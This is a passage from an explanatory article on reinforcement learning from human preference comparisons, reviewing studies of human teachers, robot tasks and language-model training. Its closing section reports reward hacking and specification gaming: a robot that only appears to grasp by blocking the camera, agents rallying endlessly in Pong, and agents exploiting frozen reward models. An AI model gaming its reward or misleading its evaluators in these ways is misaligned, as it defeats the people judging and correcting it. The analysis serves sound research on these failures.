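A step towards the goal has a regret of 0, and a step away has a regret of 2, because the agent needs another step to undo it. The regret of a clip is the sum of these numbers over its steps, so negative regret has the same form as partial return, with 0 and −2 in place of the rewards. An algorithm that assumes partial return but receives answers based on regret will therefore learn values close to 0 and −2 for the two kinds of step and treat them as rewards, although the real reward is −1 for both.

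In this case the mistake does no harm. An agent that receives 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away does best to walk straight there, as it does under the real reward. Learning is also easier, because the agent finds out immediately which step is better. Under the real reward both steps get the same penalty, so the agent has to reach the goal before it can learn this. Knox and colleagues proved that the best policies are always the same under both rewards when the learned values are exact. In 100 small grid tasks, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm also learned faster from the mistaken reward, even when the values were only approximate.

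The problem arises because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. The fit could just as well assign 1.5 to a step towards the goal and −0.5 to a step away. An agent could then pace back and forth indefinitely, earning 1 point for every two steps. Walking to the goal would earn 7.5 points and then nothing more, so without a discount factor, the best policy under this reward is never to reach the goal.

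Knox and colleagues checked how often this happens by comparing two uses of the same learned values. One trained an agent with the values as rewards. The other skipped training and had the agent take the highest-valued action in each state, a choice the zero point cannot affect. The two differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of those 75, the direction of the difference depended, as predicted, on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop.

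They recommend a partial fix, which is to pad clips that end early with steps in which nothing happens and the reward is defined as zero. Comparisons with these clips help set the zero point, though in their tests the values moved most, but not all, of the way to where they should be. The 2017 researchers avoided the problem more simply, by removing endings that depend on the agent's behaviour.

A program following the regret model gave every answer in these tests, so they don't show that real people's answers produce the same learned values. The argument does explain why the 2017 formula could succeed with people who judge by regret. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on the formula because the learned reward often gave agents an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

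### Training people to fit the formula

Another option is to keep the formula and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports several attempts to do this, all but one using the delivery van. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, another website for paid participants, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group learned to judge by partial return, another learned to judge by regret, and the control group had no such training. Each group ended up with ten people, who each answered 50 comparisons from the same set of 500 pairs.

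In training, the partial return group learned to calculate a clip's "score so far". The regret group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most that the van could still earn. Because both clips in a pair started from the same square, ranking them by this number is the same as ranking them by regret. Both groups then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and read a warning against judging by the other group's rule. Judging by the pay, the session probably took about half an hour, roughly twice as long as one without training.

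Both trained groups' answers fitted the intended model clearly better than the control group's did, but only the regret training improved learning. The researchers attribute this to the partial return model, which can leave part of the reward undetermined even when people follow it faithfully.

The trainees rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group 4.2. This fits the Mechanical Turk results and is perhaps the most direct evidence that regret is closer to how people naturally judge behaviour.

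Here too the researchers discarded participants for failing a quiz or preferring a crash, removing 19 of 49 people and recruiting replacements. They removed 9 of the 19 people in the control group, 9 of the 19 in the partial return group, and only 1 of the 11 in the regret group. Learning to think about the whole route may have helped people understand the task, or the difference may be luck, since the groups are small. Either way, the uneven filtering makes the comparison between groups a little less clean than random assignment suggests.

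Three other experiments varied the approach:

- In the first, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to the video, without telling people to use it. About 40 people in each group gave usable answers, and both kinds of number pulled the answers towards the matching model. This was a proof of concept, because a system that could display the number would already know the reward.
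- In the second, people trained on the van and then judged clips from a different game, in which a spaceship has to reach Earth. Ten people per group took part. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not change the answers significantly. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group reported more trouble concentrating.
- In the third, only the question changed. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another. The first rewording had a small but significant effect and the second had none that was significant, with nine people per group after the removal of 33 out of 60.

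In the spaceship experiment, one group received half an hour of training in partial return, the rule that the 2017 method assumes. Their answers fitted the partial return model less well than the untrained control group's answers fitted the regret model.

A later version of the rewording experiment added tunnels that drop the van at a random place, so that good decisions could have bad results. None of the questions shifted answers significantly towards the model the researchers intended, and one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved them towards regret instead. Wording evidently affects the answers, but the researchers could not reliably control how. A one-line question on the screen of a teaching system can therefore change what the agent learns.

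In all of these studies, researchers told people in advance exactly how many points each event was worth, so the results show how people translate a known goal into comparisons. None of the studies tested whether people can work out what matters while watching the clips.

### Sixteen people and a pole

In the grid studies, researchers learned a reward from a fixed set of answers and then calculated the best route directly. Other experiments are closer to the 2017 setup because people teach the agent while it trains. Muslimani and Taylor ran one to test whether their method, which pre-trains the reward model on bad behaviour, would keep its advantage with human teachers instead of simulated ones.

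The 16 recruits were nine men and seven women aged between 18 and 70. Seven taught an agent to swing a pendulum up and balance it, and 12 taught one to balance a pole on a cart, so three did both. Each person taught one agent with PEBBLE and one with PEBBLE plus the pre-training, using 40 comparisons per agent for the pendulum and 48 for the cart. Participants watched the two clips in each comparison one after the other, could replay them as often as they liked, and pressed a key to choose the better one or mark a tie.

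The pre-trained method beat plain PEBBLE on both tasks, with a significant difference in either the final score or the speed of learning. On the cart, it did about as well with people as with a simulated teacher. Muslimani and Taylor take this as a sign that their simulated results carry over to people, but they do not say the same about the pendulum.

Twelve of the 16 participants worked or studied in artificial intelligence or machine learning, one in another part of computer science, and three in other fields, which makes them a strange group for testing whether ordinary people can teach. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant difference between participants with and without a computing background, which they call encouraging for non-expert users. But with at most three non-computing people in each task, only a very large difference could have been significant. On the pendulum, the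 non-computing participants' agents averaged a final score of 328, compared with 642 for the other participants' agents. The margin of error on the 328 was 408, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with a very large one. On the cart, the non-computing participants' agents had a slightly higher final score, 649 compared with 614.

The comparison by education is weaker still. On the cart, agents taught by people with only a high school diploma scored 6,248 on the measure of learning speed, against 11,044 for agents taught by people with degrees. The reported p-value is 0.794, but the test may have been one-sided and unable to detect worse results from people with less education. On the pendulum, the averages for education are practically identical to those for computing background, yet the two p-values, 0.742 and 0.258, add up to 1, as they would if one-sided tests pointed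 in opposite directions. The sample is too small to show that people with less education did worse, but the comparison doesn't support the claim that background makes no difference.

The instructions resembled those used in 2017. A researcher went through them with each participant in person, showed videos of success and failure, and supervised a practice round. Participants who followed the written advice needed little judgment of their own. It said that the clip with the higher pole is better, even if both attempts are bad, and that a pole spinning rapidly in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves.

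A method that needs fewer comparisons saves the teacher little time if the teacher has to wait while the agent learns. Each of these sessions took between an hour and an hour and a half for 80 or 96 answers, which the 2017 contractors would have given in four to eight minutes. Some of the time went on instructions and practice, and much of the rest was presumably spent waiting, because the agent has to practise between batches of questions. The pendulum's 40 questions came in four batches and the cart's 48 in six, with 20,000 steps of training between batches. Muslimani and Taylor chose these two tasks because people could finish them in a reasonable time, and both are among the simplest in the benchmark.

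### Five volunteers and an engineer's first guess

A human teacher's answers go further if the agent already has some idea of the task. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, split the reward into two parts:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a)).$$

The first part, $r^0$, is a rough reward written by an engineer or a language model, or learned from demonstrations, before training. The second part, $r'$, is a neural network trained on comparisons in the usual way, except that it also receives the value of $r^0$ as an input. It learns to correct $r^0$ wherever the teacher's answers contradict it.

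The first guess at the reward can be quite poor. In simulated tests, a guess that rewarded the opposite of the right behaviour still led to full success on one task, because the network learned to reverse it. Agents trained on the rough rewards without comparisons never exceeded 60 percent success in the same set of tests.

The human test used a Meta-World task in which a robot arm has to open a window. Five volunteers watched pairs of clips side by side and chose one with the left or right arrow key. The budget was 400 comparisons, collected 20 at a time during the first 200,000 steps of training. The rough reward only encouraged the arm to bring its gripper close to the window. Over five runs, the combined method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which performed poorly with so few answers.

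The first guess helps a human teacher in particular because an arm that already hovers near the window gives the teacher something to judge from the start. Two clips of an arm flailing in mid-air are hard to tell apart, a difficulty Akrour's group had noted in the early stages of training.

The experiment has two flaws, though, as evidence that non-experts can teach a task without a reward function. The gripper distance is itself a crude reward function, and somebody with access to the simulator's coordinates had to write it. The interface also displayed each clip's total reward above the video. Cao and colleagues call this number a soft reference, arguing that people do not judge by total reward alone. But the researchers asked volunteers to avoid ties, so that every question would produce a usable answer, and a volunteer who was unsure could simply pick the clip with the higher number.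 The experiment on the delivery van showed that such numbers influence people even when nobody tells them to use them. The volunteers may therefore have partly passed on the benchmark's score, as a simulated teacher does.

### Where people and simulated teachers differ

The grid studies suggest that, unlike the usual simulated teacher, people mostly don't judge clips by partial return. Even so, agents taught by people and by simulated teachers often end up with similar scores. In the 2017 robot tasks, one or two human answers taught an agent as much as one simulated answer, and in Muslimani and Taylor's cart task the two kinds of teacher did about equally well.

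How well a simulated teacher can stand in for a person probably depends largely on the kind of reward. In the corridor, every step carries the same penalty, so a clip's partial return doesn't measure progress and people have to judge the clip some other way. In the pole tasks, the aim is to get the pole upright, and anyone can see how high it is in a two-second clip. A person and a program that both look at the pole's height will give much the same answers, whichever formula describes those answers better. The written advice brings their answers closer together, since the researchers who wrote it knew what the benchmark was measuring. On tasks like these, a simulated teacher is a reasonable stand-in for a well-briefed person.

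Human and simulated answers lead to different results when the score depends on details that people miss, as in Qbert, or care less about, as in Pong. Agents trained on simulated answers scored higher in those games, while agents trained on human answers scored higher in Enduro. Simulated results can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and it is hard to predict which.

It is also unclear whether a method that outperforms others with simulated teachers will do so with people. Muslimani and Taylor cite a 50-person study by Metcalf and colleagues (2024), which found that preference-learning algorithms gave different results with simulated and human feedback. Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment is more reassuring, but it compared only two methods, one an extension of the other. Many published rankings of methods have not been tested with people.

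People also often change their answers when they believe that a learning system will be trained on those answers, according to work by Treiman and colleagues cited in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They sometimes override their own judgment to instil a norm that they think the system should have. The simulated teachers in the experiments described so far don't do this. It may be a good thing if the norm is what the person wants the agent to learn, but the choice models used here don't account for it.

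The frequency of plain mistakes also matters, but the studies with recruited people provide surprisingly little evidence about it. Ibarz and colleagues put their contractors' error rate at 5 to 10 percent. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of similar error rates, using a simulated teacher on a task in which the arm presses a button. MRN, one of the methods built on PEBBLE, succeeded 16 percent of the time when 10 percent of answers were wrong, and 2 percent of the time when 15 percent were wrong. Adding a hand-written first guess raised these figures to 99 and 46 percent, so even with an engineer's help, the increase in errors cut the success rate by more than half. The grid studies could have shown where untrained people fall in this range, but they excluded anyone who even once made the most obvious mistake, preferring a crash.

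## Physical robots and language models

Nearly all the robots in the experiments so far have been simulated, so falls do no damage and practice can run faster than real time. The 2017 backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice. A physical robot would need the same 70 hours in real time, plus time for repairs.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 methods of judging what a robot has done, and explain why this is harder than checking a proof or a computer program. Cameras and other sensors give an imperfect view, so even a finished task can be hard to recognise, and a gripper may only appear to hold an object. Every test of a policy takes time on a real machine. One wrong action can break something, so a verdict at the end may come too late. Two successful attempts can also differ in speed, safety and quality. Across the survey, the cheaper and quicker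 a judgment was to get, the less it revealed about whether the robot had done what people wanted. Human judgments are closest to what people want, but they are slow and expensive.

A simulator also supplies a true reward to check the result against. With a physical robot, researchers define success themselves and usually count how many of 10 or 20 attempts achieve it. If five of ten attempts succeed, the real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. Some researchers therefore use human comparisons for the final test too. In RoboArena, one of the systems in the survey, people compare the behaviour of finished policies without knowing which policy is which, and their answers produce a ranking.

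Learning by trial and error can also teach a physical robot bad habits. In one task in *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to press a bell from above. Without human guidance, the arm tended to rush and move sideways near the bell, which risks tipping it over. Mo and colleagues had a person take over the controls whenever the arm went wrong, and their program treated the person's action as better than the one the arm had proposed. This is a kind of comparison, but the teacher must be able to steer the robot, a skill that comparing clips was meant to make unnecessary.

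### One verdict or several

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) object to asking which of two attempts at a long task is better overall. If one attempt is faster and the other is safer, the question has no clear answer. Their robot had to put a slice of toast on a plate with a spatula. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another might use the spatula but drop the toast. If the answers split evenly, the Bradley–Terry formula fits them best when the two attempts have equal rewards. The reward model then learns nothing about hygiene or dropping food.

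Short clips make the problem worse, because one may show the robot laying a plate and the other placing a fork. Torne and colleagues therefore show the teacher two whole attempts side by side. The teacher picks the better attempt on each of several named qualities, such as speed, cleanliness or care. The teacher can also mark the attempts as equal on a quality, but the program discards those answers, whereas the 2017 method learned from ties.

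The reward model is a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on the comparisons. Its input is a question asking for the score on one quality, followed by images from two cameras. It produces a number for each moment of the attempt, based on everything up to that moment, and the sum of these numbers is the attempt's score. With $\tau$ for an attempt, $l$ for the name of the quality and $o_{1:t}$ for the observations up to time $t$,

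$$r(\tau \mid l) = \sum_t g(o_{1:t}, l), \qquad P[\tau^1 \succ \tau^2 \mid l] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau^1 \mid l) - r(\tau^2 \mid l))}}.$$

This is the 2017 choice model with two changes. Each quality has its own reward, and the reward at one moment can depend on earlier events, such as whether the robot picked up the spatula. Because each quality is written as text, the model can also learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing. In the toast task, teachers used 41 different labels, which the researchers sorted into six topics.

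The robot does not then search by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high reward. Instead, the training goes as follows:

1. The reward model scores every recorded attempt on every quality.
2. The program rescales the scores so that each quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. The program adds the scores to the written instruction, for example "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: -2.1", and trains the policy to reproduce the actions of the attempt that earned them.
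4. The robot makes new attempts, teachers compare them, and the cycle repeats.

The policy starts from π0.5, an existing model that turns images and text into arm movements. It learns what both clean and unhygienic attempts look like. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for a high hygiene score.

Torne and colleagues tested this on a physical arm in four tasks, with about 20 attempts per method on each task. The arm had to set a table, put toast on a plate, fold a pair of shorts, and put a cube in whichever of three bowls the operator named. The table gives success rates in percent.

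| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Imitation, adding the robot's own successes | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall verdict, same number of video pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| One overall verdict, about as many answers | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Several named qualities | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

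The headline gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 75 and 37 in the last column. It comes from the four physical tasks alone, although the abstract attributes it to all six tasks, including two simulated ones. The average gain over the best competing method on each task is 30 points, which is still large. The cube task favours the new method because an operator who can give only one overall verdict cannot name a bowl. Without that task, the gain over the second-best average is still about 33 points.

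The robots in the second row were trained using only whether each attempt succeeded. They learned to put the crockery in the right places but often dropped the plates. Asking for more overall verdicts raised the average only from 33 to 34 percent. This supports the argument that the problem was the kind of question asked rather than the number of answers.

Teachers compared between 239 and 325 pairs of attempts per task, judging each pair on three to ten qualities. For the toast task, 295 pairs gave about 1,480 answers. The closest version that asked for a single overall verdict used 1,492 pairs on that task, and many more pairs than the new method on the other tasks. Each answer about a named quality took a little over half as long as an overall verdict, because the teacher watches the two videos once and then answers several questions. At that rate, five answers about one pair take about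 2.7 times as long as one overall verdict. Teachers on the toast task would therefore have spent about as long as 800 overall verdicts take, roughly half the time needed for 1,492.

These results appear to come from researchers, since three of the four authors ran the physical experiments and collected the preferences, and they describe no recruited teachers. The teachers also had less freedom than the method's name suggests. According to the appendix, they chose their own qualities only for the toast, and the qualities for the table, the shorts and the cube were fixed in advance. (Elsewhere, Torne and colleagues describe teachers writing their own qualities for the shorts too, starting with whether a fold happened at all and moving to wrinkles and alignment as the robot improved.) Somebody must also decide which qualities go into the instruction and what scores to ask for. An untrained person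 might plausibly find "which was faster?" easier to answer than "which was better?", but this experiment did not test that.

The two simulated tasks give more mixed support. In one, the robot had to put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping either. Naming qualities gave 84 percent success, compared with 79 percent for the same number of overall verdicts, a difference within the margin of error. Averaging the scores from the same several-quality reward model and giving better attempts more weight in training gave only 18 percent. In this task, how the policy used the reward mattered far more than the number of qualities.

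In the other task, a robot had to put a nut quickly on the right-hand peg, though its recordings showed fast placements only on the left one. The new method combined speed with the right-hand peg, taking 253 steps on average, compared with 334 for the next fastest method, and always succeeding. When the researchers directed the same policy to the left peg, it took 242 steps. They write that the competing policies could not switch pegs, but in their detailed results the single-verdict policies succeeded on the left peg at least 96 percent of the time, only more slowly.

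### Six questions for each person

The Stanford group got more from each pair of videos by asking several questions about it. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to ask better questions, and tested their method on recruited people. In their tabletop task, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a table holding fruit, a laptop and other objects. In their navigation task, a delivery robot chooses a route over surfaces such as grass, concrete and asphalt.

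CRED assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of the route and the distance travelled on each surface. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$ and updates it after each answer. It looks for the question with the highest expected gain in information,

$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I\big[H(w \mid I)\big],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty and $I$ is the person's answer. The formula subtracts the uncertainty expected after the answer from the uncertainty now.

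The program finds such questions by sampling several sets of weights that the person might have. One set might describe somebody who dislikes asphalt, and another somebody who only wants the shortest route. The program works out the best route for each set, then shows the person the most informative pair. In some scenes, different weights lead to the same route, so the person's answer would be useless. The program therefore redesigns the scene, for example by changing a stretch of road from grass to gravel or moving objects on the table, until the routes differ in a way that helps distinguish the weights. This requires a simulator, so participants judged routes drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene.

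Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people aged 20 to 39 on a university campus. Each person tried three methods on both tasks and made six comparisons per task. One competing method chose from random routes in random scenes. The other, adapted from the 2017 approach, trained a policy on the program's current best guess at the reward, with some random variation. The table shows median results. The correlation is between the learned reward and the one the researchers intended, and 1 is perfect.

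| Method | Correlation, tabletop | Correlation, navigation | Mental workload (lower is better) | Ease of choosing, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random routes in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

The difference between the correlations of 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other differences were. Tung and colleagues suggest that some participants did not follow the instructions, which may explain a few outliers.

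The instructions matter here, as in the 2017 experiments. The researchers told people to prefer behaviour that avoided carrying the coffee over electronics and avoided asphalt roads, and warned them that crossing grass might use more energy. The study therefore measures how well people can pass on a goal they were given. The engineers had also made the goal easy to find by leaving only four or five weights to learn. Six answers carry at most six bits of information, enough to pick one of 64 equally likely possibilities. That is enough to estimate those weights roughly, but far too little to teach a neural network what a laptop is from camera images. Within those limits, this is decent evidence that people who did not build the system can teach it a simple preference in a few answers, though Tung and colleagues do not report how many of them had technical training.

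The researchers then used the learned rewards on physical robots. They show this in a video but give no success rates, so the video shows that the approach can work outside the simulator, but not how reliably.

### From ten answers to thousands

Another approach is to have a program extend a few human answers to many more clips. In SBS's *로봇이 '좋은 행동'을 배우려면?*, a South Korean television report about teaching robots good behaviour, Chang D. Yoo of the university KAIST says that in a drawer-opening experiment about 10 human-rated examples can be turned into about 10,000. The numbers in the underlying paper, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, are slightly different.

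The method uses a video model, trained on a large collection of clips of everyday human activity, to turn each clip into a list of numbers. Similar behaviour should get similar numbers. A technique called optimal transport then matches clips that a person has judged with clips that nobody has judged. The judged clips are like piles of sand and the new clips are like holes. The program fills the holes with the least total effort, and moving sand between similar clips takes little effort. The more sand moves from one clip to another, the better they match.

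Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the program has to guess which of two new clips, C and D, the person would prefer. A and B each hold half the sand, and C and D each need half. In the cheapest plan, A sends 0.4 to C and 0.1 to D, while B sends 0.1 to C and 0.4 to D. The program multiplies the amounts for each way of pairing the clips and subtracts:

$$0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15.$$

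The largest possible result is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the score is $0.15/0.25 = 0.6$. C resembles the winner and D the loser, so the program records that C is better. If the amounts were 0.3 and 0.2, the score would fall to 0.2. In the simulated arm tasks, the program kept only answers that scored above a threshold between 0.35 and 0.45, so it would discard an answer with a score of 0.2. With ten human answers, the program adds up the evidence from all ten.

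The KAIST group expanded ten answers to 10,000 pairs in simulated walking and hopping, and to 50,000 pairs in simulated arm tasks, including opening a drawer. A simulated teacher supplied the ten answers in every test but one. For one hopping dataset, the researchers used human answers that another group had published, because even large numbers of simulated answers had not worked with any of the methods. Ten human answers alone gave a score of 37 on this dataset, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's level. Adding the expanded answers raised the score to 91, slightly more than the 88 from training on the true reward. This result is the best match for the claim on television, and it is unusual for human answers to succeed where simulated ones fail.

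For the physical test, the researchers steered a robot arm with a keyboard to record 40 or 50 attempts at lifting a banana and at opening a drawer. About half of the attempts succeeded. A person compared 5 pairs of clips for the banana and 10 for the drawer. The program expanded these to 2,000 and 3,000 pairs.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Banana | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 2 | 4 |
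| Reward model trained on the human answers alone | 5 | 5 |
| Reward model trained on human and expanded answers | 8 | 7 |

The results fall in the expected order, but ten attempts are too few to be sure of it. If the expanded answers made no difference, chance would produce a lead as large as the one on the banana task about one time in six, and as large as the one on the drawer task about one time in three. The questions may also have been unusually easy, because half the recordings were failures, and anyone can see whether a robot has lifted a banana. Distinguishing a careful grasp from a rough one would be a harder test, since the video model may not detect the difference. The researchers acknowledge that biases in the video model can pass into the learned reward.

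The recordings were the main expense in this experiment, since ten comparisons take only about a minute. According to the SBS report, one recording of a robot picking up a simple object costs around 20,000 won, and one of a complex two-handed task costs nearly 50,000. Someone who can operate the robot has to make them. A non-expert could have answered the questions in this test but would have needed help with most of the other work.

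*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no human comparisons on the new task. It learns from comparisons on related tasks, on the assumption that people tend to have some of the same preferences across tasks, such as efficient movements and a stable hold on objects. On two manipulation benchmarks and one locomotion benchmark, it matched or beat methods trained with real human feedback. It would not learn preferences specific to the new task.

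People can also train physical robots by scoring behaviour instead of comparing clips. *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) tested human scores of a robot's peeling, with one score per attempt, one per 60 steps or one per step. Scoring every step gave the best balance between labour and results, because a reward model could learn from a small number of scored attempts and score the rest. On attempts it had not seen, the model ranked more than 90 percent of pairs in the same order as the human scores. Scoring every step of a video is more demanding than picking the better of two clips, so it probably suits non-experts less well.

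### When a model answers instead

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) replaces the human judge with Google's vision-language model Gemini, which compares the clips given only a written description of the task. The method then trains the policy directly on Gemini's answers, using contrastive preference learning, so it doesn't need a reward model. The researchers report that this beat the competing methods on manipulation tasks with a physical robot, starting from recordings of imperfect attempts.

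*PRIMT* (2025) checked model answers against those of human experts and found that vision-language models were generally more accurate when the two clips looked more different. It combines these models with text-only language models, which were expected to do better when the clips differ in the order and timing of events.

*Preference VLM* (2025) describes a compromise in which a vision-language model answers first and a person answers only the uncertain cases. The program picks those cases by measuring how far the vision-language model's answers diverge from the reward model's predictions. This saves labour where the answer is obvious, but it misses any case where the two models agree on the wrong answer.

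Someone with no technical training can write an instruction such as "open the door", but the model then decides which way of opening the door is better.

### Text in place of clips

The method is now most widely used to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. OpenAI applied it to text in 2019, and in 2022 used it to make GPT-3 better at following instructions. As with clips of behaviour, people compare outputs, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well.

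For language models, the teacher reads two or more answers to the same request, and the reward model gives each whole answer one score. The language model already writes fluently before the comparisons begin, and training penalises it for drifting too far from that starting point. In the 2022 work, contractors ranked several answers at a time, and a ranking of four answers without ties gives six comparisons.

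About 40 contractors did the work. They were not machine-learning engineers, but OpenAI chose them with a screening test and gave them detailed instructions. They agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons, which shows that judging the quality of an answer is much less clear-cut than judging whether a pole is upright.

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. Mathematics and code have well-defined checks that are easy to run, as Wan and colleagues point out, so a program can often supply the reward. Models also do some of the comparing. In 2022 Anthropic had a language model pick the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. In January 2026 the company wrote that its model Claude also ranks possible responses for training.

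## Recorded failures

An agent trained on comparisons can earn a high predicted reward while doing something no teacher wanted, much as the CoastRunners boat did with its game score. The teacher may have been unable to see what mattered, or may have seen it and judged it badly. The teacher's answers may also have been right, but the reward model generalised wrongly from them to behaviour nobody had compared. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) separate errors in the human feedback from poor generalisation by the reward model. Feedback errors are worth splitting further, because a better camera won't help a teacher who sees the behaviour clearly but judges it badly.

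### The gripper in front of the camera

In 2017 OpenAI reported training a robot to grasp objects by having people choose between clips of its attempts. The robot instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, point out that the teachers saw the robot from a single viewpoint. A flat video shows direction well but depth badly. The gripper covers the object on the screen from anywhere on the line between the camera and the object, but it can grasp the object at only one place on that line. A teacher who honestly prefers clips in which the gripper seems to be on the object will reward hovering as well as grasping, and hovering is much easier because it needs no control of the fingers. Dharna and colleagues say that optimisation can lead a model to "deceptively shape" what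 the person sees. That wording is stronger than the evidence requires, since an agent that simply repeats whatever earned reward would also learn to hover.

OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, and reported that this dealt with "this particular problem". The fix is narrow because the lines don't show whether the grip is strong enough to lift the object, or so strong that it would crush an egg. More comparisons of the old video would not have helped, because every honest answer about it rewarded the hovering. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, evaluators with a partial view are certain to produce this kind of result.

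OpenAI gave no figures for this task, so it is unclear how often the trick appeared. The task is not among the fifteen benchmarks and three new behaviours in the 2017 paper. The trick complicates the claim that non-experts can teach agents this way, because somebody had to notice it, and a teacher who saw only those clips would have had little reason to suspect anything.

### Endless rallies in Pong

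When Christiano and colleagues collected all the clip comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes rallied endlessly instead of trying to score. A simulated teacher made the comparisons using the game's score, so human error in viewing or judging the clips cannot have caused the failure.

An untrained Pong agent misses nearly every ball. Its clips differ mainly in whether it has just lost a point, and few, if any, show it winning one. The reward model can learn from such clips that losing a point is bad, but little about winning. An agent trained on that reward does best by returning the ball for ever, because winning the point would add nothing to its reward and would start a new rally that it might lose.

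Leike and colleagues explain the rallies slightly differently. When feedback stops early, the reward model has to predict rewards for situations it received no feedback on, and its predictions can be too high. In their explanation, the model overrated rallying, whereas Christiano and colleagues say it had captured only part of the true reward, but either error would produce the same video.

A reward model whose ratings are right on average can still mislead the agent, because training searches for the behaviour with the highest rating. Suppose the model correctly rates the behaviour the teacher wants at 1. It also rates 100 unfamiliar behaviours, all worth 0, and its errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each has only about a 2 percent chance of being rated above 1, but the chance that at least one is rated that high is about 90 percent.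 If the agent finds such a behaviour, it will prefer it to the one the teacher wanted.

The remedy was to keep asking the teacher for comparisons throughout training. Once the agent starts to rally, the teacher sees clips of rallies and prefers any clip in which the agent wins a point. Trained this way, the Pong agent came within a point of the maximum score. This remedy is much more general than the white lines, since it can correct any mistaken reward whose results the teacher can see and judge. However, the agent must occasionally happen to do something better, so that the teacher has a better clip to choose.

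The method requires people to be available throughout training. In 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, people answered a batch of questions about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between batches. At that rate, a full run of 50 million steps takes about ten days, although answering the questions takes only about nine hours in total.

### Atari agents and frozen reward models

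Ibarz and colleagues also used their nine Atari games to test what happens when nobody corrects a finished reward model any longer. They froze the reward model from a successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had a fully trained reward model from the first step, which might be expected to make its training easier than the original.

In no game did the new agent do significantly better than the one that had trained alongside the reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward rose during training while the game score fell sharply.

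The reward model had been corrected only for behaviour the first agent tried. Whenever that agent found a loophole, the teacher saw clips of it and gave answers that closed it. A new agent can behave differently and find loopholes that the first one never reached. Ibarz and colleagues add that learned rewards match the score only roughly over short stretches, so an agent can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gives reward as the player approaches a treasure, the agent may earn a lot of reward by approaching it repeatedly and never picking it up.

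"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) reports that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen, meaning it was no longer updated with human feedback. It concludes that continued feedback can prevent this in Atari games. Even with continued feedback, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the human's answers were wrong. The agents and benchmarks are from 2018, but the result is a good reason not to treat a finished reward model as a reusable definition of the goal.

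The human answers in the same experiments show what happens when the teacher can see well enough but rewards the wrong thing. The contractors' preference for hitting the ball over scoring in Pong and Breakout was one case. Another came from Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game full of traps, in which the score does not go down when the player dies. The contractors marked deaths down anyway, as most people would, and the agent became passive. (Montezuma's Revenge is also unusually sensitive to wrong answers, so plain slips explain part of the poor result there.)

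The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This would be sensible advice for a person, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The agent presumably received as much reward for repeatedly setting off towards a door as for going through it.

The contractors judged what they saw, as instructed, and a teacher may reasonably want an agent that avoids dying, so it is a little harsh to call their answers wrong. But the agent learned to stand still, which nobody wanted, and collecting comparisons throughout training did not prevent this. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations guided exploration more consistently than people's attempts to encourage it, but demonstrations need someone who can play the game. Better instructions might also help, if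 whoever writes them knows which sensible-looking preferences will lead to unwanted behaviour.

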